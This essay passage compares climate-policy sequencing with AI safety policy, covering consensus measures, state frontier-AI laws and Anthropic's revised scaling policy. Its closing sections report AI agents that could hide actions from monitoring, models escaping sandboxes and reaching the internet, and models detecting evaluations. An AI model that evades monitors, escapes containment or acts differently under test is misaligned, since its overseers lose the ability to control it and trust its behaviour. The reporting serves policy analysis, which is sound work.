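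*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) recommends presenting green behaviour as a step towards the larger goal of limiting climate change. This fits the nudge experiments, in which support for the tax recovered when people were told honestly how much the nudge would achieve. It also suggests a flaw in the Clinton administration's 1993 forecast, which encouraged Americans to think the easy step was enough.

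### Whether talk of adaptation weakens support for emission cuts

People had a similar worry about adaptation long before these experiments. If a town's residents learn that a sea wall can protect them, they may care less about emissions.

A small loss of support for emission cuts would be reasonable. Suppose that in a warmer climate, floods would cause $10 million of damage a year in a region, and that emission cuts would prevent half of it. The cuts are then worth $5 million a year to the region. If better drains reduce the damage to $4 million, cuts that halve it are worth only $2 million. Residents would then have reason to spend somewhat less on cutting emissions, but they would be wrong to conclude that drains had dealt with the whole problem.

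But planning for floods can also make climate change seem more real. Evans, Milfont and Lawrence reported in 2014 that people who considered local adaptation became more willing to reduce emissions. Urban, Vačkářová and Badura ran a test in four countries and concluded in 2021 that adaptation and mitigation do not undermine each other. These results may differ from those of the nudge experiments because a sea wall doesn't offer an easier way to cut emissions, so someone who wants lower emissions still needs another policy.

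These experiments measured attitudes, so they can't show how governments divide their budgets. A finance minister with a fixed climate budget can't spend the same money on both a sea wall and a wind farm, whatever the public thinks. Still, the evidence so far suggests that fear of losing public support was a poor reason to avoid discussing adaptation.

### What came before carbon prices and large emission cuts

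In *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) found that countries with many climate policies were more likely to adopt a carbon price, the opposite of what we would expect if easy measures usually displaced costly ones. They sorted national climate policies into eight types, including regulations, subsidies, information campaigns and carbon pricing, and recorded when each country first used each type in each of six sectors. Pricing tended to come last in 12 of the 15 countries with a carbon price, compared with about two if the order had been random.

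Each country also received a score from 0 to 48, the number of combinations of policy type and sector it had used. Countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year scored about 11 points higher than randomly matched countries that had not. The average time between their other policies and the carbon price ranged from about 5 years in the European Union to 18 in Canada. Countries with higher scores also tended to start with a higher carbon price, though that result depends more on which countries are in the sample.

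This is good evidence against the idea that earlier climate policies generally prevent carbon pricing, but weaker evidence that they cause it. A government that always did the easiest thing first would leave carbon pricing until last even if the earlier policies did nothing to help. A government that already planned a carbon price might also adopt other policies to prepare for it. Linsenmeier and colleagues recognise this second possibility and don't claim that the relationship is causal. The link between policy scores and carbon pricing weakened when they accounted for differences between countries, such as income and fossil fuel reserves.

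The sample also limits what the pattern can show. Five of the 15 countries adopted the same EU trading scheme in 2003, so their decisions were not independent. The sample excludes Finland, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Poland because their data were incomplete, but these countries adopted carbon pricing early and might not have followed the usual order. By 2020, several of the largest emitters had used as many kinds of policy as other countries had when they adopted a carbon price, but had not adopted one.

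The score doesn't measure cost either. A leaflet about insulation counts as much as a strict standard for power stations. The study therefore can't show whether cheap policies led to carbon pricing or only expensive ones did.

Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, examined 1,500 policies that 41 countries introduced between 1998 and 2022. They first looked for sectors where emissions fell unusually far compared with what other countries' experience would predict, then for policies that could explain the falls. They found only 63 successful interventions, which together cut emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, at most roughly a twentieth of what the world emits in a year.

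Most of the successes combined several policies. British power companies cut their emissions under a minimum carbon price, subsidies for renewable energy and a plan to close coal-fired stations. US transport emissions fell after a mix of subsidies, tax incentives and efficiency standards. The OECD's *What works* (2025) finds that carbon pricing, regulation and subsidies tend to work well in developed countries, but that carbon pricing has been less reliable in developing ones, partly because prices were too low.

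These results suggest that easy measures are a poor substitute for costly ones but can work well alongside them. They are weaker evidence about which should come first, because a combination can succeed whether governments adopt its parts together or ten years apart. The method may also miss the main achievement of the German tariffs. If subsidies in one country make solar panels cheaper everywhere, emissions gradually fall in the comparison countries too, so the country that paid for the subsidies doesn't stand out.

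### When early measures led on

In California and Germany, early measures led to further ones when they created firms that would profit from the next. A wind company that did well under one renewable energy target had a reason to campaign for a higher one. By contrast, a company that installed efficient lights under an American voluntary scheme saved money and had no further interest in climate policy. An early measure can also make later ones cheaper, as Germany's tariffs did by bringing down the price of solar power, or build an agency that can enforce them, as California's smog rules did. Most lists of no-regret measures leave out these effects, and a measure such as loft insulation can be an excellent investment without changing anyone's politics.

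Firms that an early policy creates may want to keep it rather than move to a stricter one. Pahle and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy companies opposed replacing their subsidies with a stricter carbon price, which would threaten their business. They also describe a worry that North American gas companies, which helped cut emissions by displacing coal, will resist deeper cuts. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, similarly warn that companies may capture excessive profits and that countries may become locked in to early policies, even though they think the sequence works politically.

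Even successful subsidies may leave much of the difficult work still to do. In *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, Luo, Peng and colleagues modelled the American economy under a government that starts with subsidies and turns to penalties later, and found that the government would still need penalties of a similar size. Summarising the results in *How climate policies that incentivize and penalize can drive the clean energy*, Clark writes that subsidies can spread clean technology quickly but can't stop climate change unless polluters also pay.

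If that is right, starting with subsidies must help mainly by making the penalties easier to pass, since it doesn't make them much smaller. The model can't test this political effect, because it deals only with emissions and costs. NEIS Center's *What About Emissions* also points out that it studies subsidies and penalties in sequence, although many countries use both at once.

Political support for subsidies can arrive too late to protect them, as it did recently in the United States. Congress passed very large clean energy subsidies in 2022 and cut many of them short in 2025, when the country still had no national carbon price. Companies that had gained from the subsidies lobbied to keep them but could not save them all. The German scheme had more than a decade to build support before its costs caused a crisis.

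Governments can also keep an early policy in place by protecting those it hurts most. By 2016 Germany had at least partly exempted more than 2,100 companies from its renewable energy surcharge. These companies used about a quarter of the country's electricity. The exemptions reduced opposition from heavy industry but made other customers pay more. Such concessions can be temporary. The EU initially gave power companies free emission permits and later made them buy permits at auction.

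A government can make the next step more likely by linking it to the first in advance. A coastal town, for example, can name the sea level at which it will build a larger wall. When Germany was deciding how to close its coal-fired power stations, a researcher quoted in PIK's *Overcoming barriers for climate policy* advised it to close a few gigawatts by regulation within a few years and to tie those closures to a higher carbon price in the following decade. The closures alone might not have lowered total emissions for long, because other power stations could have burned more coal in their place.

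## The case for AI measures that every side accepts

People who worry about AI disagree about what the danger is, while people who worry about climate change broadly agree on that, even if they disagree about its size. Some fear that terrorists will use an AI system to design a biological weapon. Others fear systems that pursue goals nobody intended and that people can't switch off. Still others think the real problem is harm that AI already does, such as fraud and discrimination. Experts disagree about which threat models (accounts of how AI could cause great harm) are realistic and how soon the harm might come.

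The no-regret argument is that a government can act before people agree on which threat model is right, by starting with measures that help under every one. A consensus AI measure is a policy that people with different threat models, or none, can all support. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommends a version of this approach to campaigners. They would treat governments' level of interest in AI safety as fixed and propose policies that also genuinely serve other goals, much as Stephen Schneider's tie-in strategies did for the climate in the 1980s.

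People can agree on a measure that fails the no-regret test. Suppose that testing AI systems would cost $50 million a year and bring $20 million of ordinary benefits, such as fewer faulty products. Someone who fears misuse thinks the tests would also prevent an average of $100 million of damage a year, for a net gain of $70 million. Someone who fears losing control of AI thinks they would prevent $200 million of damage, for a net gain of $170 million. Both support testing, though neither believes in the danger the other fears. But someone who expects neither danger sees a loss of $30 million. Testing would be a no-regret measure only if its ordinary benefits were at least $50 million.

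### The usual candidates

Advocates repeatedly propose five measures. Outside evaluators would test advanced systems, so that developers aren't the only judges of their own products. Developers would publish safety plans explaining what dangers they look for and what they will do if they find one. They would report serious incidents to a government office. They would protect their model weights, the numbers that encode what a system has learned, because a thief who copies them can run the system without its safeguards. Finally, governments would hire technical staff who understand the systems.

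The table shows how each might turn out if no catastrophe threatened. The last column rests on judgement, not on measured costs.

| Measure | Ordinary benefit | Likely result without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Finds unreliable or biased products | A gain from tests for everyday faults, a loss from tests for weapons knowledge |
| Published safety plans | Little | A small loss |
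| Incident reports | Warn of fraud, privacy breaches and bad advice | A gain if they cover everyday harm |
| Protection of model weights | Keeps trade secrets safe | A gain against ordinary thieves, a possible loss against foreign spies |
| Government technical staff | Better purchasing and law enforcement | A gain from a modest team |

Incident reporting and technical staff in government are the strongest candidates for no-regret measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, reviewed the evidence on AI risks and found that some harms were already well established, including scams, sexual images made without consent, biased decisions and violations of privacy. A reporting system that covered these would be useful even if AI never became more dangerous. Governments also buy AI products and enforce existing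 laws against the companies that make them, so they need people who can judge what a product does.

Protecting model weights would be worthwhile too, but companies already have a strong reason to guard such valuable property. The old objection to no-regret measures applies here, since a measure that is worth taking anyway might be taken without a rule. A rule makes a difference mainly when it demands more security than the company would choose, and that extra security is harder to justify if theft of the weights would not endanger the public.

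### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, want to reconcile researchers who study AI's present harms with those who study the dangers of far more advanced systems. They borrow an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. It suits cases where a shared problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments with very different philosophies could accept.

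They thought the two groups of AI researchers could agree in four areas: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, limits on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and protection of people from hidden manipulation. One researcher might support rules against disinformation to protect the next election, and another because a badly informed society will handle advanced AI badly. None of the four is among the five measures advocates now usually propose, so the consensus, or at least what advocates expect it to be, has changed in a few years.

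Stix and Maas argue that experts have more influence when they present a united front. They contrast a bitter public quarrel about nanotechnology in 2003 with two successes. At a 1975 conference, biologists agreed on safety standards for genetic engineering, and scientists who opposed missile defences helped bring about a 1972 treaty limiting them. These cases suggest that united experts can influence policy, but they are weaker evidence for measures that every side accepts, because the biologists and the arms control scientists largely agreed about the danger as well as the remedy.

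Stix and Maas also describe three weaknesses of such agreements. An agreement may suddenly break down when AI changes, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may stop a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. People may also agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible" development, which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas consider this the worst outcome and advise people to agree on specific actions, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

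### One list of policies from two opposed forecasts

In 2025 two groups with very different expectations about AI tried to write down what they agreed on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass human abilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had published *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Members of both groups attended a workshop that July, spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

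*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in Asterisk, sets out what the two groups agree on. Both want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, and governments to build technical expertise. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who look for faults. They regard many such actions as "sensible in any possible future world", which is close to the definition of a no-regret measure.

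The statement is good evidence that people can agree on a list of policies without agreeing on a forecast. It does not show that the policies are cheap, because it includes no cost estimates. For example, the authors agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centres, technology companies and government decisions. A company that hoped to save money by automating its operations might miss out on large savings under such a rule.

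The agreement may also be temporary. All the authors thought that AI able to match top human experts at virtually everything would probably not arrive before 2029. Their advice diverges after that. The *AI 2027* authors expect most methods of controlling AI to fail as systems become more capable than people, so they think it is essential to solve alignment, the problem of training AI to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in other controls. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side disputes six of their claims, including that control is enough without alignment. The normal-technology side explains in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a "middle ground" is hard to find.

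The two groups have therefore agreed to develop measurements that would show which forecast is coming true, but they have not agreed on what governments should do when a measurement reaches a certain point. If they settled that in advance, the measurements could work like the sea levels in an adaptation pathway.

### Measures that produce evidence

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on the most expensive AI models, and asked three academic leaders for advice. The resulting expert report does not endorse any particular law. Narayanan and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of catastrophic risks, were among those who commented on a draft, though commenting does not imply endorsement.

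An international panel led by Bengio described an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless, but those that wait for better evidence may be unprepared for a sudden advance in AI. In their report, Bommasani and Singer's team responded by recommending measures that produce evidence, such as public disclosure, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of harmful incidents. People who disagree about the risk can all support these measures because each side expects the evidence to prove it right.

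*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the history of internet security to show the value of acting early. Engineers designed the early internet for a small group of users who trusted one another, and researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student released a program that spread to between 5 and 10 per cent of connected computers within a day. The underlying weaknesses remained when the network opened to businesses and the public, and because of lock-in it was by then largely too late to build in better security.

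The report also draws on climate history to argue for independent checks. ExxonMobil's own researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. The report suggests that outside assessment could have helped policymakers make better decisions. That is plausible, but policymakers did not depend on ExxonMobil for evidence. Academic researchers were making similar projections, and the US Department of Energy had its own research agenda by 1980. Governments received much of the evidence and still put off costly action. The case for disclosure is stronger in AI if developers know things about their systems that outsiders cannot find out.

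### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock (2026) develop the argument most fully in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. They assume that within ten years AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody can predict what form this will take. They also assume that governments will have to oversee such a powerful technology in some way, and will need years to prepare.

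Their list includes all five usual candidates, along with protection for whistleblowers, secure ways for governments to share information, and rules that officials can quickly update. They use SB 1047 to show why quick updates matter. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. It was built on an earlier model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's limit would have required a new bill, whereas a regulator could have changed it much faster.

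Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on expert staff and reporting systems that would let it prevent $60 billion of damage in a crisis, instead of $20 billion. The preparation would be worth $40 billion in a crisis, so it would pay for itself on average if the chance of a crisis were above 2.5 per cent. If no crisis came, the government would lose whatever part of the $1 billion had no use outside a crisis.

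This is a low-regret measure, not a no-regret one, by the definitions used in climate policy. Winter and Bullock call their proposals "win-win", but they concede that the policies "would mostly be redundant" if AI progress stalled. They mean that companies would lose very little and taxpayers would bear the cost. They call the strategy radical because they think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. Someone who is sure that AI will not transform society has no reason to agree to that spending.

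Winter and Bullock argue that the stakes are so high that public money hardly matters, yet they reject measures that would slow innovation. Stakes that high might also justify giving up a lot of innovation. They answer that the possible benefits of advanced AI may be as great as the dangers, and that research would continue in authoritarian countries if democracies restricted it. People who want strict rules dispute both points, so the proposal doesn't entirely avoid the argument about risk.

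A measure can also help under one threat model and do harm under another. People who mainly fear that a government will use AI to entrench itself in power may not want officials to gain more authority over the technology. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason. They think most of their measures, such as better safety testing, would do little to help a government threaten its own citizens.

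Their essay raises the same question as the energy efficiency gap: if these measures cost so little, why haven't governments already taken them? The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring companies building the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would have had to send one email every few months. No company the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea, but some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

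Hiring AI experts into government has also proved difficult, although both main American parties say they want more of them there. Private companies can pay many times what a government can, and government hiring is slow. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, which has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, spends far less than Winter and Bullock think it should. As with home insulation, a measure that looks cheap may have costs that the estimate leaves out, or may lack anyone determined to get it done.

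### Whether weak rules reduce the largest risks

Light rules probably do little directly to address the worry that advanced AI could kill everyone. A published safety plan doesn't make a system safe, and a system clever enough to be that dangerous might behave well in a test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* noted in 2025 that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. People who worry about extinction may want an international ban on building superintelligent AI until someone can show that it is safe.

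Light rules could still help to bring about stricter ones. A government can't enforce a ban unless it knows who has the computers and expertise to build advanced systems, which it could learn through registration. Whistleblowers and incident reports would make it harder for a company to conceal an alarming failure, and learning of one might persuade the public that stronger action was necessary. But light rules could also make stricter ones less likely, if politicians came to feel they had already dealt with AI.

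Suppose campaigners estimate the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent. Light rules have an even chance of passing and would reduce the risk to 9.9 per cent, so a campaign for them would lower the expected risk by 0.05 percentage points. The same effort spent on a ban would make the ban one percentage point more likely to pass, and a ban would reduce the risk to 2 per cent, so that campaign would lower the expected risk by 0.08 points. If passing light rules also made a ban one point more likely, the campaign for light rules would lower the expected risk by 0.09 points and would be the better choice. If passing them made a ban one point less likely, the campaign for light rules would lower it by only 0.01 points.

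The campaigners' choice therefore depends on whether small steps help or hinder large ones, and the evidence is mixed. In climate policy, small measures have sometimes displaced larger ones and sometimes helped bring them about. Psychologists have studied whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one, and a 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues found inconsistent results.

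Campaigners often don't have to choose between strict regulation and measures that every side accepts. An organisation that spends nearly all its time on a ban can still endorse a disclosure bill in an afternoon, unless the bill is competing with a stronger one. Bullock (2026) argues that people who want strict regulation should still prefer radical optionality to the status quo. The choice is harder for a small group of lobbyists who have one meeting with a senator and can ask for only one thing.

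### Lack of evidence as a reason to act

Other critics worry about the demand that governments wait for more evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are easier to measure in a laboratory than others. A danger without precedent also leaves no record until it happens. In the same way, a run of successful space shuttle flights encouraged engineers to neglect warnings before the Challenger disaster.

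Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to disclose a product's contents on a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

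Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025. Britain, Canada and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. Casper and colleagues support most of the consensus measures, and object to people using the lack of consensus or evidence as a reason to delay them.

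They also criticise proposals that are too easy to accept. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article by 17 researchers, called for steps such as classifying AI risks and listing possible policies. Casper and colleagues found these steps "extremely easy to agree with" but too vague to be useful, and noted that other researchers had already classified the risks. Five of the 17 researchers had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and the article did not specify those ties. Five of the 17, including Rishi Bommasani, worked on the California report, of which he was one of two lead writers. That later report is more specific, since it names disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting as tools.

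Casper and colleagues compare recent calls for evidence with statements by defenders of tobacco in 1965 and by Fred Singer, who opposed climate action in 1990. The similarity is striking, but it can't show that today's sceptics are wrong, because people who honestly doubt a risk and people who want to protect an industry will both ask for more evidence. The comparison better supports process rules, since sceptics who sincerely want evidence should welcome measures that collect it.

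### Whether even light rules cost too much

Some sceptics also reject light rules. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should not go beyond existing regulation until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer favours "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and leave the rest to voluntary standards. On this view, a new rule has a cost and no proven benefit, so it fails the no-regret test.

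One concern is that the cost falls more heavily on small companies. A $500,000 outside audit would take 0.005 per cent of annual revenue at a company with revenue of $10 billion, and 10 per cent at one with $5 million. Legislators can exempt small companies, but they then have to define which companies or models count as advanced, and the DeepSeek example shows how quickly a definition can go out of date. Disclosure can also reveal trade secrets to competitors. Different rules in each of the fifty states would multiply the paperwork, although Winter and Bullock considered this problem almost entirely hypothetical in April 2026.

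Sceptics also worry about what officials will do with their new powers and information. Bullock compares granting these to handing the government a hammer and trusting it not to imagine nails, and he admits he can't promise it will use its powers well. The history of nuclear energy gives some support to this worry. Winter and Bullock accept that excessive regulation arguably made nuclear power too expensive, and that hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. If light rules lead to heavy ones, a sceptic should count part of the harm done by the heavy rules against the light ones.

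Casper and colleagues reply that new evidence would have to persuade policymakers before they adopted stricter rules, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. This answers the charge that stricter rules would follow automatically, but it is less convincing to someone who expects officials to overreact to a frightening report. Winter and Bullock add that companies have their own reasons to want competent regulators, because a government that knows little about AI may respond to a crisis with badly designed rules.

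The California report cites seat belts as an example of a safety rule that did not hold back an industry. The US government required them in new cars from 1968, against opposition from carmakers, and estimates that they have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades. But while officials can count road deaths before and after a rule, nobody can yet make a similar count for AI safety plans. Casper and colleagues call the harm from unnecessary registration paperwork "practically negligible". The estimate of one email every few months is for a rule that never took effect. Both claims are reasonable, but neither measures what companies spend to comply.

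### What California and New York have enacted

California and New York have enacted some of the consensus measures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws require developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents.

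Winter and Bullock note that the leading companies were already publishing similar plans voluntarily. The laws therefore place little burden on those companies and change little at first, though a company can no longer stop publishing its plans. California also protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else has to rely on the state's general whistleblower protections, which cover reports of lawbreaking. Neither state requires outside evaluators to test a model before its release.

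## How far the climate record applies to AI policy

In July 2026 Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring outside audits. From January 2028 the largest AI developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the act takes effect in January 2027 and follows the other two states' laws. Developers must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone could soon die or be badly injured, according to *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), a summary by the state's Republican senators. Senator Edly-Allen called the law bipartisan in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

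Audits are a light measure because a developer that passes one can keep training larger models. The costly AI measures are limits on training or deployment, along with a way for countries to verify that others comply. Easy climate measures sometimes helped bring about costly ones and sometimes replaced them. Whether that record applies to AI policy depends on how similar the AI measures are to the climate ones.

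### What the cheap measures return

Researchers can measure the return on loft insulation from gas meter readings, although in Michigan it was less than a third of the forecast. Nobody can yet measure the return on an AI safety audit. The Illinois duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If an audit cost $500,000, such a developer would spend less than 0.1 per cent of that revenue on it. Someone who expects no danger from AI would probably still count this small cost as a loss. As measures become more expensive, agreement on AI measures is therefore likely to weaken faster than agreement on insulation.

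Some AI measures have an advantage over loft insulation because they also produce information about the risk. For example, when METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, they found several new weaknesses. AI agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

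It is easier to find a flaw by testing than to measure a danger. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its work on biological weapons risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. People who disagree about the danger may still disagree after seeing the same results.

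### How long the costly measures take

Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte's argument for starting slow measures early applies to emission cuts because those cuts can take decades. Stopping a training run takes much less time. Legislators may need months or years to write a limit into law, but nobody has to build anything before a company can obey it.

Verification between countries is closer to being the main barrier. Governments would have to agree on what to count, find the computers that can train advanced models, and inspect them without exposing each other's secrets. They would also need to prevent the theft of models, since a limit on releasing a model does little if a foreign intelligence service can copy it. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

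Suppose governments need six years to negotiate and build a verification system. If dangerous AI is ten years away, they can spend the first four years on light measures alone, but if it is five years away, they are already a year late. The start date therefore depends on a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive, which people can avoid discussing when they pursue only consensus measures. However, governments could begin by developing and testing inspection methods, which would cost little and wouldn't require them to agree to any limits.

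AI also changes quickly while governments prepare. Illinois enacted its audit requirement about 18 months before it takes effect. Researchers often measure AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. If that task length doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in 18 months. A system that could handle a two-hour task when the governor signed the law would have successors that could handle a 45-hour task when the audits begin.

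The four-month figure is uncertain. Anthropic gave it as a rough estimate in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days based on progress since 2024, and at about 196 days based on progress since 2019. Over 18 months, projections based on these two rates differ tenfold.

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | about 70-fold |
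| 4 months (Anthropic) | about 23-fold |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | about 7-fold |

METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, and leading systems had reached that length by the spring of 2026, so it is hard to tell which rate still holds. A 23-fold increase in task length also doesn't make a system 23 times as dangerous. The audits will be up to date when they start, because auditors will examine whatever plan a company is following at the time. But the delay means that for 18 months Illinois will not require anyone outside the company to check its plan.

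### Who gains from the next step, and who can undo this one

Germany's solar subsidies created companies that defended the subsidies and campaigned for more. The Illinois law may similarly create auditors that defend and campaign for audit requirements. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has defended not submitting more of its safety reports to outside review by arguing that no well-established organisations exist to do the work. A legal requirement for yearly audits would give such organisations paying customers, who would be hard to find without it.

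Audit firms would have good reason to support stricter audits, but much less reason to support a limit on training, which would leave them fewer models to examine. Germany's renewable energy companies reportedly opposed a stricter carbon price for a similar reason. AI developers may also support some rules, particularly those they already meet but their competitors don't. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

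Climate measures usually have effects that last after a government abandons them. Insulation stays in the loft after the subsidy ends, and solar panels stayed cheap after Congress cut support for clean energy. AI rules have fewer lasting effects. Software repairs last, and officials keep some of what they have learned, but if a legislature repeals an audit requirement, the audits can stop the next year.

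So it matters who can change each measure. Only the Illinois legislature can repeal the state's audit duty, and it has to do so in public. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy propose changes to that policy, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust, according to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

Even a law may secure compliance with an inexpensive measure but not a costly one. Latham & Watkins reports that Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Fines of that size would make a $500,000 audit cheaper than a violation, but they would not stop a company from training a model it expected to earn billions.

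### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, around if-then commitments. For example, if a model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the measures weren't ready, but the company dropped the commitment in February 2026.

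The pledge had been weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version also let it do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, politics had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If the four-month doubling trend held, a company that stopped improving its systems for a year would fall behind competitors whose systems could handle tasks eight times as long.

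The United States and Australia gave the same reason for avoiding costly emission cuts. Anthropic's new policy contains a condition like the one Australia attached to its 1990 target. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that their model is safe, and Anthropic can't yet make an equally strong case for its own. It will also delay one if it is clearly in the lead and can't yet show that the catastrophic risk is contained.

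Anthropic replaced the pledge with regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. It kept its existing safeguards. Although replacing a demanding promise with easier disclosure looks like displacement, the reports probably didn't cause the change, because Anthropic's stated reasons for it would have applied without them.

The reports may have made the change easier to accept. Williams and Freund disliked it at first but became more favourable, largely because they valued the reports and the list of goals. Their shift is consistent with disclosure displacing stronger commitments, but also with their having looked again and found the new policy better than they expected. But thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some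 now regard all such promises as worthless.

The same policy is also the best example in AI of a cheap measure leading to further ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with such policies by December 2025. California and New York then required the largest developers to publish safety plans, and Illinois added audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this last step as moving from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its methods work.

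Pahle and colleagues would ask whether the early policies removed an obstacle to the later laws. They plausibly did, since legislators could point out that the leading companies were already doing most of what the laws required. That is a reason to expect more rules of the kind companies already follow, but it doesn't help a legislator who wants to stop companies from doing something profitable.

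### The training pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. It restarted on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

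During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws and restricted its networks. It reported that the agents had found no route they could easily exploit while evading its monitors.

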